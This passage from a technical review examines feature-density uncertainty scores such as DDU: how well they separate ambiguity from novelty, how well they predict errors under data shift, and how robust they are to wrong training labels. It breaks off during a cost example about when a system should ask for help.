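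To combine the results, they average each score over the test set and correlate this average with the network's error rate across the retrained networks. Let a and n be the ambiguity and novelty scores, and let the subscript show whether the experiment changed the label noise or the amount of data. The Uncertainty Disentanglement Error (UDE) is then

UDE = ¼ ( |ρ(a)_noise − 1| + |ρ(n)_data − 1| + |ρ(a)_data| + |ρ(n)_noise| )

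A perfect pair of scores has a UDE of 0. If someone used total uncertainty for both scores and it followed the error rate exactly in both experiments, all four correlations would be 1 and the UDE would be 0.5.

De Jong and colleagues tested deep ensembles, MC dropout, and two methods that randomly vary a network's weights, DropConnect and Flipout. They used two image datasets, a table of wine measurements, and recordings of brain activity. With the usual entropy split, the average UDE ranged from 0.36 for Flipout to 0.46 for MC dropout. An alternative that estimates ambiguity as a variance in the class scores did worse, at 0.51 to 0.73. Nearly every pair based on the entropy split was consistent, but none was reliably orthogonal.

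They also trained an ensemble of three networks from scratch on ImageNet. The table gives the size of each correlation, ignoring its sign.

| Score | Label noise changes | Amount of data changes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected entropy (ambiguity) | 0.999 (ideal: 1) | 0.947 (ideal: 0) |
| Mutual information (novelty) | 0.015 (ideal: 0) | 0.974 (ideal: 1) |

The UDE is 0.248, and almost all of it comes from expected entropy, which changed with the amount of data. Mutual information came close to the ideal in both experiments. But each correlation is based on only four training sets and a single run. A score that rose with moderate noise and fell with heavy noise could also have a correlation near zero.

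This result is more favourable to ensembles than the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues. De Jong and colleagues dispute part of that benchmark's reasoning. They prove that if ambiguity and novelty are correlated in the data, two accurate scores must also be correlated, so a high correlation between scores isn't enough to show that they have failed. A low correlation isn't enough to show that they work either, since a random number is uncorrelated with softmax entropy but doesn't measure novelty. The correlation of 0.15 for the Mahalanobis score and the plain classifier is meaningful only because each also did well on its own task.

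Pretraining may account for some of the disagreement between the studies. When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned an ensemble on CIFAR-10 from a single pretrained network, its UDE was 0.545, compared with 0.332 for one trained from scratch. Members that start from the same weights probably stay too similar to disagree much. Mucsányi and colleagues used pretrained networks on ImageNet, which could have raised their correlations. But their correlations were even higher on CIFAR-10, where they trained from scratch, so pretraining can't be the whole explanation.

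### Tests of feature densities

None of the methods that de Jong and colleagues tested uses a feature density, and more recent work has not filled this gap. The *probly* benchmark of November 2026 includes both DDU and CIFAR-10H, but it uses CIFAR-10H's human votes only to evaluate methods that output sets of labels or sets of probability distributions. Inoshita and Ueno tested an ensemble rather than a feature density. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* found that feature density responds to novelty and not to ambiguity, while predictive entropy responds to ambiguity. However, its ambiguous images were artificial digits.

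Mukhoti and colleagues trained DDU on growing subsets of Dirty-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which is close to the first half of the UDE test, but they did not run the second half, which uses label noise.

Applying the UDE to DDU would take care, because log-densities from different networks are hard to compare, and a single extreme value, like those from the smallest subsets of Dirty-MNIST, would dominate an ordinary correlation. De Jong and colleagues suggest rank correlation for scores that aren't linearly related to accuracy. This would limit the effect of extreme values, but it wouldn't correct for changes in feature scale. One solution would be to record, for each test image, the share of held-out familiar images that have a lower density under the same network.

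The UDE also averages over the whole test set, so a good result wouldn't show that the scores are right about individual pictures. The human votes are better suited to checking individual pictures. The most direct test of DDU on natural images would be to correlate its density score with the vote entropy of each photograph, and Mucsányi and colleagues already had everything needed to do this. A correlation near zero, like the Mahalanobis detector's, would show that DDU doesn't score photographs as more novel when people disagree about them.

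## Does the density score predict errors when the data shift?

A classifier trained on clear photographs may later have to label foggy ones. The classes stay the same, but the data have shifted. Users then need to know that the photographs have changed and which predictions are wrong. A score that is excellent at detecting the change can still be useless for finding the errors.

Suppose a network labels 95 of 100 clear photographs correctly, and their log-densities are spread evenly between 1,000 and 1,400. In fog, it labels only 70 of 100 correctly, and every log-density falls by 500. The foggy photographs' log-densities lie between 500 and 900, so the density score separates them perfectly from the clear ones, with an AUROC of 100. But the fog has not changed how the photographs rank by density. If density was unrelated to correctness before, it still is, and the AUROC for telling wrong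 predictions from right ones among the foggy photographs is 50.

Mixing the two sets raises the score's AUROC for predicting errors to about 72, although the score still detects only fog. Of the 35 errors in all 200 pictures, 30 are on foggy ones, compared with 70 of the 165 correct predictions, so low density is now a sign of error.

### Two measures of error prediction

Postels and colleagues ran the main test of error prediction under shift. They compared softmax entropy, MC dropout and ensembles of ten networks with six methods that need only one forward pass. Three of these were DUQ, SNGP and DDU. The others also estimate the density of features, but they keep the features informative in other ways:

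- MIR, an earlier method of their own, trains the network to reconstruct its input as well as classify it, then fits Gaussians to the features.
- DCU also fits Gaussians, after long pretraining in which the network learns to tell individual pictures apart.
- PostNet trains a normalising flow for each class together with the network.

They trained the networks on clean CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 pictures and tested them on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which apply 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, at five severity levels. The main text gives the architecture as ResNet-50, but the appendix describes a ResNet-18 with 100 features. For each corruption, they pooled the clean test pictures with all five severities, so a score could partly predict errors just by detecting the corruption, as in the fog example.

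Their first measure is the AUROC for telling incorrect predictions from correct ones. The second is the relative area under the lift curve (rAULC). To compute it, we sort the predictions from most to least certain. For each share q of the list, starting at the certain end, we divide the accuracy within that share, F(q), by the accuracy expected from a random order, F_R(q), which equals the overall accuracy. Averaging these ratios and subtracting 1 gives the area under the lift curve:

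AULC = −1 + Σ s F(qᵢ) / F_R(qᵢ)

Here s = 1/N, where N is the number of predictions. The rAULC is the AULC divided by the AULC of a perfect ordering. It is 1 for a perfect ordering, 0 on average for a random one, and negative for one worse than random.

With four predictions, of which one is wrong, the two measures depend on where the wrong one comes in the list:

| Position of the wrong prediction | AUROC | rAULC |
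|---|---|---|
| Fourth (least certain) | 100 | 1 |
| Third | 67 | 0.56 |
| Second | 33 | −0.11 |
| First (most certain) | 0 | −1.44 |

The rAULC penalises confident mistakes most. Each step an error moves towards the certain end of the ranking lowers the AUROC by the same amount but the rAULC by a growing amount, because an early error lowers the accuracy of every share that includes it. Postels and colleagues call both measures "calibration", but the measures depend only on the order of the predictions, so they can be applied to a log-density, which is not a probability.

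### Results on corrupted photographs

DDU's density score came last on both datasets by both measures:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, AUROC | CIFAR-10-C, rAULC | CIFAR-100-C, AUROC | CIFAR-100-C, rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 78.2 | 0.708 | 76.2 | 0.596 |
| MC dropout | 86.6 | 0.829 | 81.8 | 0.726 |
| Ensemble | 85.0 | 0.833 | 82.4 | 0.713 |
| SNGP | 83.3 | 0.766 | 78.8 | 0.623 |
| DUQ | 77.3 | 0.614 | did not converge | did not converge |
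| PostNet | 78.4 | 0.676 | 74.3 | 0.603 |
| DCU | 79.4 | 0.706 | 75.0 | 0.558 |
| MIR | 79.0 | 0.697 | 72.6 | 0.514 |
| DDU | 67.3 | 0.441 | 63.5 | 0.339 |

Softmax entropy beat DDU by 11 points on CIFAR-10-C and almost 13 on CIFAR-100-C, although Postels and colleagues had expected softmax entropy to do poorly under shift because it measures ambiguity. DDU's network was as accurate on clean images as the plain network, so a weaker classifier does not explain the gap.

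There is good reason to doubt the size of this gap, because the study's version of DDU represents the method poorly. It got an AUROC of only 66.3 when telling CIFAR-10 pictures from house numbers, while Mukhoti and colleagues had reported 94.8 with a ResNet-50. Their network also classified 94.9% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 88.4% here. Postels and colleagues had reimplemented all the methods in TensorFlow, and it isn't clear what went wrong.

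The other methods are more informative because most of them did detect house numbers:

| Method | Detecting house numbers | Predicting errors on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| DCU | 99.2 | 79.4 |
| Ensemble | 93.7 | 85.0 |
| SNGP | 92.5 | 83.3 |
| MIR | 91.6 | 79.0 |
| MC dropout | 88.5 | 86.6 |
| DUQ | 84.3 | 77.3 |
| DDU | 66.3 | 67.3 |

DCU was almost perfect at detection but only about a point better than softmax entropy at predicting errors. MC dropout was about eleven points worse than DCU at detection but seven points better at predicting errors. On CIFAR-100-C, DCU and MIR, which both fit Gaussians to features as DDU does, predicted errors slightly worse than softmax entropy. A better implementation of DDU would probably have scored well above 67, but these results give little reason to expect its density to predict errors better than the same network's entropy.

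### Light and rain in simulated driving

Postels and colleagues also tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, sky, building and so on. In one test, they applied the same kinds of corruption to photographs from the Cityscapes collection. In the other, they trained the networks on midday scenes from four towns in the driving simulator CARLA, then gradually lowered the sun from directly overhead to 5 degrees below the horizon and, separately, increased the rain in four steps.

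The table gives the AUROC for telling wrongly labelled pixels from correctly labelled ones.

| Method | Corrupted photographs | Simulated light and rain |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 81.5 | 85.4 |
| MC dropout | 84.6 | 84.3 |
| Ensemble | 83.5 | 86.3 |
| SNGP | 83.3 | 85.3 |
| MIR | 72.9 | 74.4 |
| DDU | 73.1 | 46.7 |

In the simulator, DDU did slightly worse than chance, with an rAULC of −0.04. This is worse than it looks, because the test again mixed familiar and shifted scenes. Errors became more common as the light faded, so the AUROC should have been above 50 if the density had simply fallen with the light.

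Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently outperformed softmax entropy, but in the simulator SNGP was slightly worse on both measures. Only the ensemble had a higher AUROC than softmax entropy there, and the difference was less than a point.

### Why detecting corruption and predicting errors can come apart

Mukhoti and colleagues also used CIFAR-10-C. They plotted the AUROC for telling corrupted images from clean ones at each severity, averaged over corruption types, for a Wide-ResNet, two ResNets and a DenseNet. In their results, the density score outperformed the other single-network methods on all four architectures.

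This is consistent with the results on error prediction, because in the detection test every corrupted picture counts as novel, whether or not the network labels it correctly. If the network recognises a foggy lorry, a high density counts against the score in the detection test but in its favour in the error test. Postels and colleagues point out that a method can detect shifted data without using the classifier's predictions, whereas predicting errors requires information about them.

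They attribute the poor results to information in the features that has no bearing on whether a prediction is correct. The earlier example with two features shows how this can happen. The 4s had their mean at (0, 0) and the 9s at (6, 0), and only the first feature distinguished them. Suppose fog moves a 4 to (0, 5). Its log-density falls to −15, but the network still labels it correctly and with near certainty. The half-closed numeral at (3, 0) has a log-density of −6.3, and the network will be wrong about half the time. Density therefore ranks the foggy 4 as the more likely error, when the half-closed numeral is. Softmax entropy ranks them correctly because it depends only on the first feature.

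The same reasoning may explain why ensembles did well. Postels and colleagues scored them by mutual information, and a change in the image can raise that score only if it changes the output of at least one network.

Their second explanation is that the density comes from one fixed set of weights and so leaves out uncertainty about what the weights should be. This could explain why ensembles and MC dropout did better than single networks, but it can't explain why density did worse than softmax entropy, which also comes from one set of weights.

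Neither of DDU's scores can detect an error if the shift makes one class look like another. If the fog instead moved the 4 to (6, 0), its features would match those of a typical 9, giving it a high density and almost no entropy. Something like this may have happened in the simulator. Postels and colleagues show outputs from networks that labelled nearly the whole sky as building when the sun was below the horizon. They don't show DDU's output, but if DDU's features for a dark sky resembled those of buildings, a large block of wrong pixels would have had high densities.

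Density can also find errors better than entropy does. Mukhoti and colleagues tested DDU on unshifted data from Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs with a label for every pixel. They measured how often confident labels were right, how often wrong labels were marked as uncertain, and a combination of the two. DDU, apparently scored by density, beat softmax entropy, MC dropout and an ensemble of three on all three measures. In one photograph, the network mislabelled a large patch. Density was low across the patch, while softmax entropy was high only along the edges of objects.

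Softmax entropy had a similar weakness in the simulator, even though it ranked pixels well over the whole test. In the darkest scenes, it was high near object borders but low over large areas that the network had labelled wrongly. A density score could therefore help catch such confident mistakes even if it does not rank all predictions well.

### Density as a filter

Defenders of DDU can object that Postels and colleagues tested only half of the method, because DDU uses density to reject novel inputs, not to rank every prediction.

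How much the filter helps depends on the shift. In the fog example, the usual cut-off, which rejects 1% of familiar pictures, is a log-density of 1,004. Heavy fog puts all 100 pictures below the cut-off, so the system rejects them all, including the 70 it labelled correctly. If a lighter fog lowers each log-density by only 40, the filter rejects about 11 pictures in 100, but these are no more likely to be wrong than the others, so accuracy on the rest doesn't change. Adding the filter to entropy helps only if low density identifies errors that the network makes with confidence.

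Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues tested a similar rule in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks* (2023). They note that Mukhoti and colleagues gave no results for selective classification, in which a system hands its least certain cases to a person. They also object to using density alone for every input below the cut-off, because a network can often still make sensible predictions about borderline inputs.

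Their rule converts the density score and a softmax score, which is 1 minus the top probability, to ranks. It uses only the softmax score when an input's density is high, and a weighted average of the two ranks when the density is low.

They tried the rule on eight text datasets, five of them for detecting toxic or hateful messages, with two pretrained language models, ELECTRA and BERT, which gave 16 comparisons. DDU's density alone beat the softmax score in only six. They measured performance by the area under the curve of errors against the share of cases accepted, where lower is better. For BERT on one toxicity dataset, this area was about three times as large with density as with softmax. The combined rule beat both scores in 13 of the 16 comparisons, although many of the gains were smaller than the variation between runs.

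The combined rule has an advantage because its cut-offs and weights can be tuned on validation data. With suitable settings it reduces to either score alone, so it should seldom do much worse than the better one. But tuning requires labelled examples that resemble the cases the system will meet, and these are hard to get when the data shift unexpectedly.

*Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues, 2025) applied the same rule and a revised version to clinical records. Its measure covers the first half of the rejection curve and is 0 for random rejection and 1 for perfect rejection.

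| Task | Softmax | DDU density | Original rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from outpatient visits | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Diagnostic codes for hospital records | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Predicting death from hospital records | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

On the outpatient records from a large European city's medical system, rejecting cases by density was no better than rejecting them at random, and adding density to the softmax score made almost no difference. On the diagnostic codes, density and softmax were about equally good alone and clearly better together, so each must have identified errors that the other missed.

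The last row looks similar, but its softmax figure is doubtful. The same table gives −0.27 for softmax entropy on this task. With only two outcomes, entropy and the top probability must rank predictions in the same order, so the two figures should be equal.

These studies test the two-stage idea on difficult data, but neither describes a deliberate shift between training and test data. Other evaluations also don't test whether the scores predict errors on shifted data. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024), which describes a later density-based method, uses CIFAR-10-C to test whether the method detects shift, and treats detecting misclassified pictures as a separate task. The *probly* benchmark tests selective prediction on ImageNet rather than on shifted pictures, and rejects predictions based on their total uncertainty where a method defines it. A plain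 network was highly competitive on that test.

Testing the two-stage rule on CIFAR-10-C would need no new training, because a DDU network already produces both scores. An experimenter would set the density cut-off on clean images, apply it at each severity, and rank the accepted images by entropy. They would then compare this rule with one that rejects the same number of images by entropy alone. They should compare the rules separately at each severity, so that the density filter doesn't look better merely because it separates clean images from corrupted ones.

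### From Boston to Singapore

Artificial corruptions and simulated data may not resemble the changes a system encounters in use. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) includes a test with a natural shift. It uses driving scenes from Boston to train a network that locates cars, pedestrians and other objects in three dimensions and to adjust the network's confidence, then tests the network on scenes from Singapore.

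Unlike DDU, their method uses density when correcting the network's confidence, rather than for rejecting low-density detections. In Singapore, confidence in object classes was better calibrated when the corrections included density than when they did not. The method remained reliable for the position and size of objects, which depend less on the city.

The method also helped when they corrupted the sensor data at three levels of severity. On the corrupted data, ordinary corrections no longer improved calibration much, while the versions that used density did consistently better. A density-based correction can use the fact that errors are more common in unfamiliar conditions, even if density can't identify which detections are wrong. In the fog example, it could lower the average confidence on foggy pictures from 95% to 70%, which would be correct for the group as a whole, without showing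 which 30 of the 100 predictions are wrong.

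## What happens when the training labels are wrong?

DDU uses the training labels twice, first to train the network that produces the features and class probabilities, and then to group those features by class before fitting the Gaussians. A wrong label can therefore distort both the network's training and the Gaussians, even if every new picture comes from the same source as the training data.

Error rates in training labels can be high. For CIFAR-10N, a relabelled version of CIFAR-10, three crowd workers labelled each training photograph. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) reports that 9% of the labels are wrong after a majority vote, 17% when one worker's label is chosen at random, and 40% when the worst of the three is deliberately chosen.

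### Ambiguity, mislabelling and confusion

Two nearly identical pictures in a training set may be labeled 4 and 9 because the numeral is half-closed and both labels are valid, or because it is a clear 4 and someone pressed the wrong key.

Suppose 20% of labels are wrong, and each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other nine digits. Given a clear picture of a 4, a network that learned these frequencies perfectly would assign a probability of 0.8 to 4 and 0.022 to each other digit, for an entropy of 1.36 bits. For a picture equally likely to be a 4 or a 9, the entropy would be 2.03 bits. The ambiguous picture would still have the higher entropy, but a cut-off chosen for clean labels would count both as ambiguous.

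Labellers can also confuse two particular classes. *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) simulates this by randomly swapping labels within three fixed pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and ten pairs of CIFAR-100 classes. It treats the resulting uncertainty as aleatoric, which is right in the sense that more labels from the same careless process wouldn't remove it. Careful relabelling would remove it, but couldn't settle which digit a half-closed numeral is.

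Labelling errors that follow a consistent rule are harder to notice than random ones. If the labellers mark every closed-top 4 as a 9, the labels never conflict. The network learns the wrong rule, and those images get low entropy and a high density score.

### How swapped labels distort the Gaussians

Suppose the features of the 4s and 9s have means μ₄ and μ₉ and the same covariance matrix Σ, and the two classes are equally common. Let d = μ₉ − μ₄. Someone now swaps a random fraction r of the labels in each class, while the features stay as they were. The pictures labelled 4 are then a mix of true 4s, with share 1 − r, and true 9s, with share r. Their mean is

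m₄ = (1 − r) μ₄ + r μ₉ = μ₄ + r d

The fitted mean has moved a fraction r of the way towards the 9s. The covariance now includes the variation within each group and the distance between the groups. The true 4s have their centre r d from the new mean, and the true 9s have theirs (1 − r) d from it on the other side, so the extra term is

(1 − r) r² d dᵀ + r (1 − r)² d dᵀ = r(1 − r) d dᵀ

and the fitted covariance is Σ + r(1 − r) d dᵀ. The result for the pictures labelled 9 is the mirror image.

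With a single feature, true means of −5 and 5 and a variance of 1, the numbers are:

| Labels swapped | Fitted means | Fitted variance | Density at the midpoint | Density at the true centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −5 and 5 | 1 | 0.0000015 | 0.199 |
| 5% | −4.5 and 4.5 | 5.75 | 0.029 | 0.081 |
| 10% | −4 and 4 | 10 | 0.057 | 0.061 |
| 20% | −3 and 3 | 17 | 0.074 | 0.050 |

The midpoint is five standard deviations from both classes, and almost no training picture has features there. But with 20% of the labels swapped, it has the highest density of any point, so a novel input there would be scored as more familiar than a typical 4. With DDU's usual 1% cut-off, the midpoint counts as familiar once about 7% of the labels are wrong. Moving the classes further apart doesn't help much, because at any distance the density peaks at the midpoint once about 15% of the labels are wrong.

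Accuracy does not reveal this, because the fitted Gaussians, by symmetry, still put the boundary between the classes at zero, the correct position. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) proves a similar result for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which can still approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow if labels are wrong equally often in both classes and less than half the time.

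However, the wrong labels add variance only along d, the line between the two means. In the earlier two-feature example, the shoe at (0, 8) differed from the 4s only in the second feature, so it would remain eight standard deviations away. With ten classes, wrong labels can add variance in at most nine of the hundreds of directions. The novel inputs most likely to be missed are those whose features resemble a blend of familiar classes.

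### What memorisation changes

The derivation assumes fixed features, but a large network can also fit wrong labels by memorising individual pictures. It may then move the features of a 4 mislabelled as a 9 into the cluster of 9s. If it does this for every mislabelled picture, the pictures labelled 9 form one tight cluster again, and the fitted Gaussians are as narrow as they would be with correct labels. If it does this for three quarters of the mislabelled pictures, a 20% error rate contaminates the Gaussians only as much as a 5% rate would without memorisation.

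Softmax entropy understates label noise when a network memorises its training labels. A network that learned only the general pattern of the swapped labels would output 0.8 and 0.2 for a clear 4, giving an entropy of 0.72 bits. One that memorised each label would be nearly certain every time, with an entropy close to zero. Temperature scaling can partly correct this if the held-out labels contain the same errors, but it lowers the network's confidence on every picture.

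In *Memorization-Dilation*, Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022) measured how memorisation affects the features of new pictures. They trained networks with nine hidden layers of 2,048 units on pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They replaced between 2.5% and 40% of the labels with random ones, about half of which would have been correct by chance. To measure memorisation, they summed the distances from the features of each relabelled training picture to the mean features of test pictures in its class.

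As memorisation increased, the test features of each class spread out relative to the distance between classes, roughly linearly until memorisation became large. In DDU, Gaussians fitted to tight training clusters would therefore give many familiar test pictures low densities. Setting the cut-off with held-out pictures would prevent these false alarms, but the looser cut-off would also let more novel inputs through.

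Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty, reduced memorisation at most noise levels. It also affects the ambiguity score, because with two classes and Nguyen and colleagues' setting, the target for every picture is 0.95 and 0.05, which has an entropy of 0.29 bits.

Mislabelled pictures may also end up between the clusters. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels*, plotted the training features of a DenseNet after giving 20% of the CIFAR-10 pictures random wrong labels. The mislabelled pictures were scattered like outliers around the clusters of correctly labelled pictures. Although the plot uses t-SNE, which distorts distances, it suggests that real networks move these features only part of the way.

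### Mahalanobis scores after training on wrong labels

No published study seems to test DDU on wrongly labelled data. The closest evidence is for the Mahalanobis detector, which uses a single shared covariance matrix.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested 20 detectors on 396 classifiers, covering three architectures and both human and artificial label errors. Their version of the Mahalanobis detector uses only the last layer's features, as DDU does. The table compares its AUROC with that of the top softmax probability, for classifiers trained on clean labels and on labels with real errors. Clothing1M is a set of pictures from shopping websites.

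| Training labels | Share wrong | Mahalanobis | Top softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 0% | 96.1 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10, majority vote | 9% | 87.9 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-10, one random worker | 17% | 92.4 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-10, worst of three | 40% | 86.7 | 82.5 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 0% | 80.1 | 79.9 |
| CIFAR-100, human errors | 40% | 75.0 | 70.9 |
| Clothing1M, clean | 0% | 87.1 | 77.6 |
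| Clothing1M, website errors | 38% | 91.0 | 66.0 |

Wrong labels lowered the Mahalanobis detector's score by 4 to 9 points on CIFAR-10 and by 5 on CIFAR-100, but the detector still outperformed the softmax. Small differences in the table mean little, because each figure is the best result from 18 classifiers, using the median over seven sets of novel pictures. This may be why having 9% of labels wrong appears to do more harm than having 17% wrong, and why wrong labels seem to improve the detector on Clothing1M.

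Uniformly random label errors harmed most of the 20 detectors more than the same number of human label errors. Human errors cluster on certain classes and images, so a network can learn to be less confident on those and stay confident on the rest.

In *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025) trained a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 with uniformly random label errors and averaged the AUROC over six sets of novel pictures. The last column is for a nearest-neighbour score, which is the distance from a picture's features to the closest training features.

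| Share of labels wrong | Mahalanobis | Top softmax probability | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.9 | 90.1 | 95.8 |
| 10% | 77.7 | 85.6 | 93.1 |
| 30% | 77.8 | 83.0 | 92.3 |
| 50% | 80.7 | 74.4 | 88.4 |

The softmax score fell by almost 16 points as label errors increased, while the Mahalanobis score fell by 5 and then partly recovered. But the Mahalanobis score was already the weakest of the three with clean labels, and on photographs of scenes it was at or below chance at every error rate from 10% to 50%. The nearest-neighbour score did best throughout, but its network had a different training objective, so the score alone may not explain its lead.

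Neither study shows the steady collapse we might expect from the one-dimensional example. Most of their novel pictures, such as house numbers and textures, probably differ from the training classes in directions that wrong labels don't affect. Memorisation may also have kept the fitted Gaussians narrow.

### Is the damage in the features or in the Gaussians?

A nearest-neighbour score doesn't use labels once the network is trained, so wrong labels can harm it only through the features. In tests by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, the AUROC of such a score fell from 93.6 with clean CIFAR-10 labels to 86.3 with the worst human labels. This drop of about 7 points is not much smaller than the Mahalanobis detector's drop of 9. The comparison is rough because each figure again comes from the best of 18 classifiers, but it suggests that the features account for much of the damage.

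They also compared Gaussians fitted to the full training set, wrong labels included, with Gaussians fitted to a small held-out set with correct labels. The noisy training set gave better detection. On CIFAR-10, the clean set had only 1,000 images, about 100 per class, so the training set's size evidently outweighed its labeling errors. DDU would have even more trouble with such a small set, because it needs more images per class than the network has features.

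Wrong labels also cause more mistakes on familiar pictures, and detectors often fail to separate these mistakes from novel inputs. When the top softmax probability was used to separate misclassified familiar pictures from novel ones, its median AUROC was about 50. Only four methods reached 60, including the Mahalanobis detector.

### Fitting the Gaussians robustly

Lee and colleagues, including all four creators of the Mahalanobis detector, replaced the ordinary means and covariances with a minimum covariance determinant (MCD) estimate. For each class, this method looks for the slightly more than half of the pictures whose features are most tightly clustered. The algorithm starts from a random subset, fits a Gaussian, keeps the pictures closest to it, and refits. Two rounds were enough in their experiments.

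The ordinary mean has a breakdown point of zero, meaning that even a tiny share of extreme values can move it arbitrarily far. MCD has a breakdown point close to 50% when a class has many more pictures than features.

They tested how well the Gaussians classify pictures, not how well they detect novelty. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and uniformly random errors, the test accuracies in percent were:

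| Share of labels wrong | Softmax | Ordinary Gaussians | MCD Gaussians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| 20% | 81.0 | 85.1 | 86.5 |
| 40% | 72.3 | 76.8 | 80.3 |
| 60% | 55.4 | 60.1 | 67.7 |

Ordinary Gaussians already beat the softmax, which fits the earlier result that contamination can leave the boundary between classes in place. The robust estimate improved the result by up to 7.6 more points. It could help the density score more, because contamination makes the density estimate worse even when the boundary doesn't move, but this experiment can't show that.

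Robust fitting has three drawbacks for DDU:

- It needs many pictures per class. With 5,000 pictures and 512 features, the breakdown point is still about 45%. With 500 pictures, as in CIFAR-100, the default subset would contain 506, more than the class has. Lee and colleagues did improve accuracy on CIFAR-100, but they combined several layers, and earlier layers usually have fewer features.
- It makes the Gaussians too narrow. In the one-dimensional example with 20% of labels swapped, the most compact half of each class has a variance of about 0.24 instead of 1. Engineers would have to rescale the covariance or set the cut-off with held-out pictures.
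- It discards truly ambiguous pictures as well as mislabelled ones, because both lie far from the centre of their class. Without them in the fit, DDU is more likely to count a new half-closed numeral as novel.

### Leaving the labels out

Another option is to fit one Gaussian to all the training features, so that wrong labels can affect the density only through the features. But in the one-dimensional example, this Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a variance of 26, so its density is again highest at the empty midpoint. Each class's Gaussian would have the same mean and variance if half of all labels were swapped, which is the worst distortion that wrong labels could cause.

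A mixture of Gaussians fitted without labels could recover the two clusters, but fitting it would take longer. A nearest-neighbour score also reflects the gap between them, but a system has to store the training features and search them for every new picture.

### Removing or correcting wrong labels

Filtering is meant to find wrong labels before training. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) use a classifier's predicted probabilities to estimate how often each class receives each wrong label, then remove the suspected errors. They found several label errors even in MNIST. The predictions for each picture have to come from a network that did not train on it, because a network that has memorised a wrong label will predict that label.

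Filtering also depends on the quality of the classifier. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes that careful tuning of the training settings is crucial for accurate detection, and that most methods have their own settings as well. Ambiguous pictures are a particular problem for DDU. If a half-closed numeral is labeled 9 and the classifier gives 4 a slightly higher probability, a filter may remove the picture as an error. Removing many such pictures would make the softmax too confident about new ambiguous pictures.

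Many methods filter out suspect labels during training, but high accuracy doesn't guarantee that they preserve novelty detection. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven methods designed for wrong labels, mainly with the energy score. With half the CIFAR-100 labels randomised, six of the methods had accuracies between 75% and 79%, but their AUROCs for detecting novel pictures similar to the training pictures ranged from 48 to 77. For DivideMix, which treats pictures with suspicious labels as unlabelled, the AUROC for telling misclassified familiar pictures from novel ones was about 50, compared with 71 after training on clean labels. Most of these results come from single runs.

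Loss correction keeps every picture and estimates the probability that each true class receives each label. The network can then predict the true label while the correction accounts for the errors. With half the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, Al Azad and Ibrahim got an average AUROC of 93.4 from one such method, using a nearest-neighbour score. DivideMix reached 92.6, and co-teaching, in which two networks choose training pictures for each other, reached 56.4.

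The estimates become harder to make as the number of classes grows. A correction of this kind could also lower the softmax entropy where it should be high. If many numerals are halfway between 4 and 9, for example, it may treat their conflicting labels as errors rather than as signs of real ambiguity.

### A test for DDU

Mukhoti and colleagues ran two experiments with conflicting labels, the 4% label-noise illustration and Dirty-MNIST, but neither tests the density score on clear pictures with wrong labels. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* offers some guidance from tests of other methods, where mutual information is the novelty score. On CIFAR-10, this score stayed fairly steady as label noise increased but fell when the labels became completely random. The networks then had no pattern to learn, so a low score no longer meant that they could classify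 the pictures correctly.

*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) randomises 10% to 50% of the labels and divides the relative change in the novelty score by the relative change in the ambiguity score. For DDU, the AUROC on a fixed set of novel pictures would be a better measure than this ratio, because DDU's log-densities are hard to compare between networks.

CIFAR-10N would make the experiment fairly easy to run, since every training image has both a clean and a noisy label. An experimenter could train one DDU network on the noisy labels and fit its Gaussians twice, once with each set of labels. Any difference between the two density scores would be due to the Gaussians alone. Comparing the clean-label fit with a DDU network trained and fitted on clean labels would show how much the wrong labels had damaged the features.

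## How could an AI system use the two scores to decide when to ask for help?

A system that can ask for help has at least three options for each input. It can act on its own answer, pass the input to an expert, or ask for more information about the same case. It should ask for more information about the half-closed numeral, because an expert who sees only the same picture may do no better than the network. The shoe should go to an expert, because the sender has nothing to clarify.

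Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about language models in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*. They want models to respond to uncertainty by asking questions or looking things up, whereas most language model research uses it only to accept or reject answers. They also point out that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on the available actions. For example, a request to write a job advertisement leaves the ad's length and tone open. A model can't resolve this ambiguity unless it can ask the user, in which case a single question may be enough.

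They measure a question's value by how much the answer lowers the entropy on average. If clarifying a 50/50 numeral leaves a 2% chance of error, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.14, so the question is worth 0.86 bits. The same question about the shoe is worth 0 bits.

### An example with costs

Suppose an error costs 100, asking an expert costs 5, and asking for clarification costs 8. These are the expected costs for three kinds of input:

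| Input | Act | Ask an expert | Ask for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 | 6 | at least 8 |
| Ambiguous | 50 | 55 | 10 |
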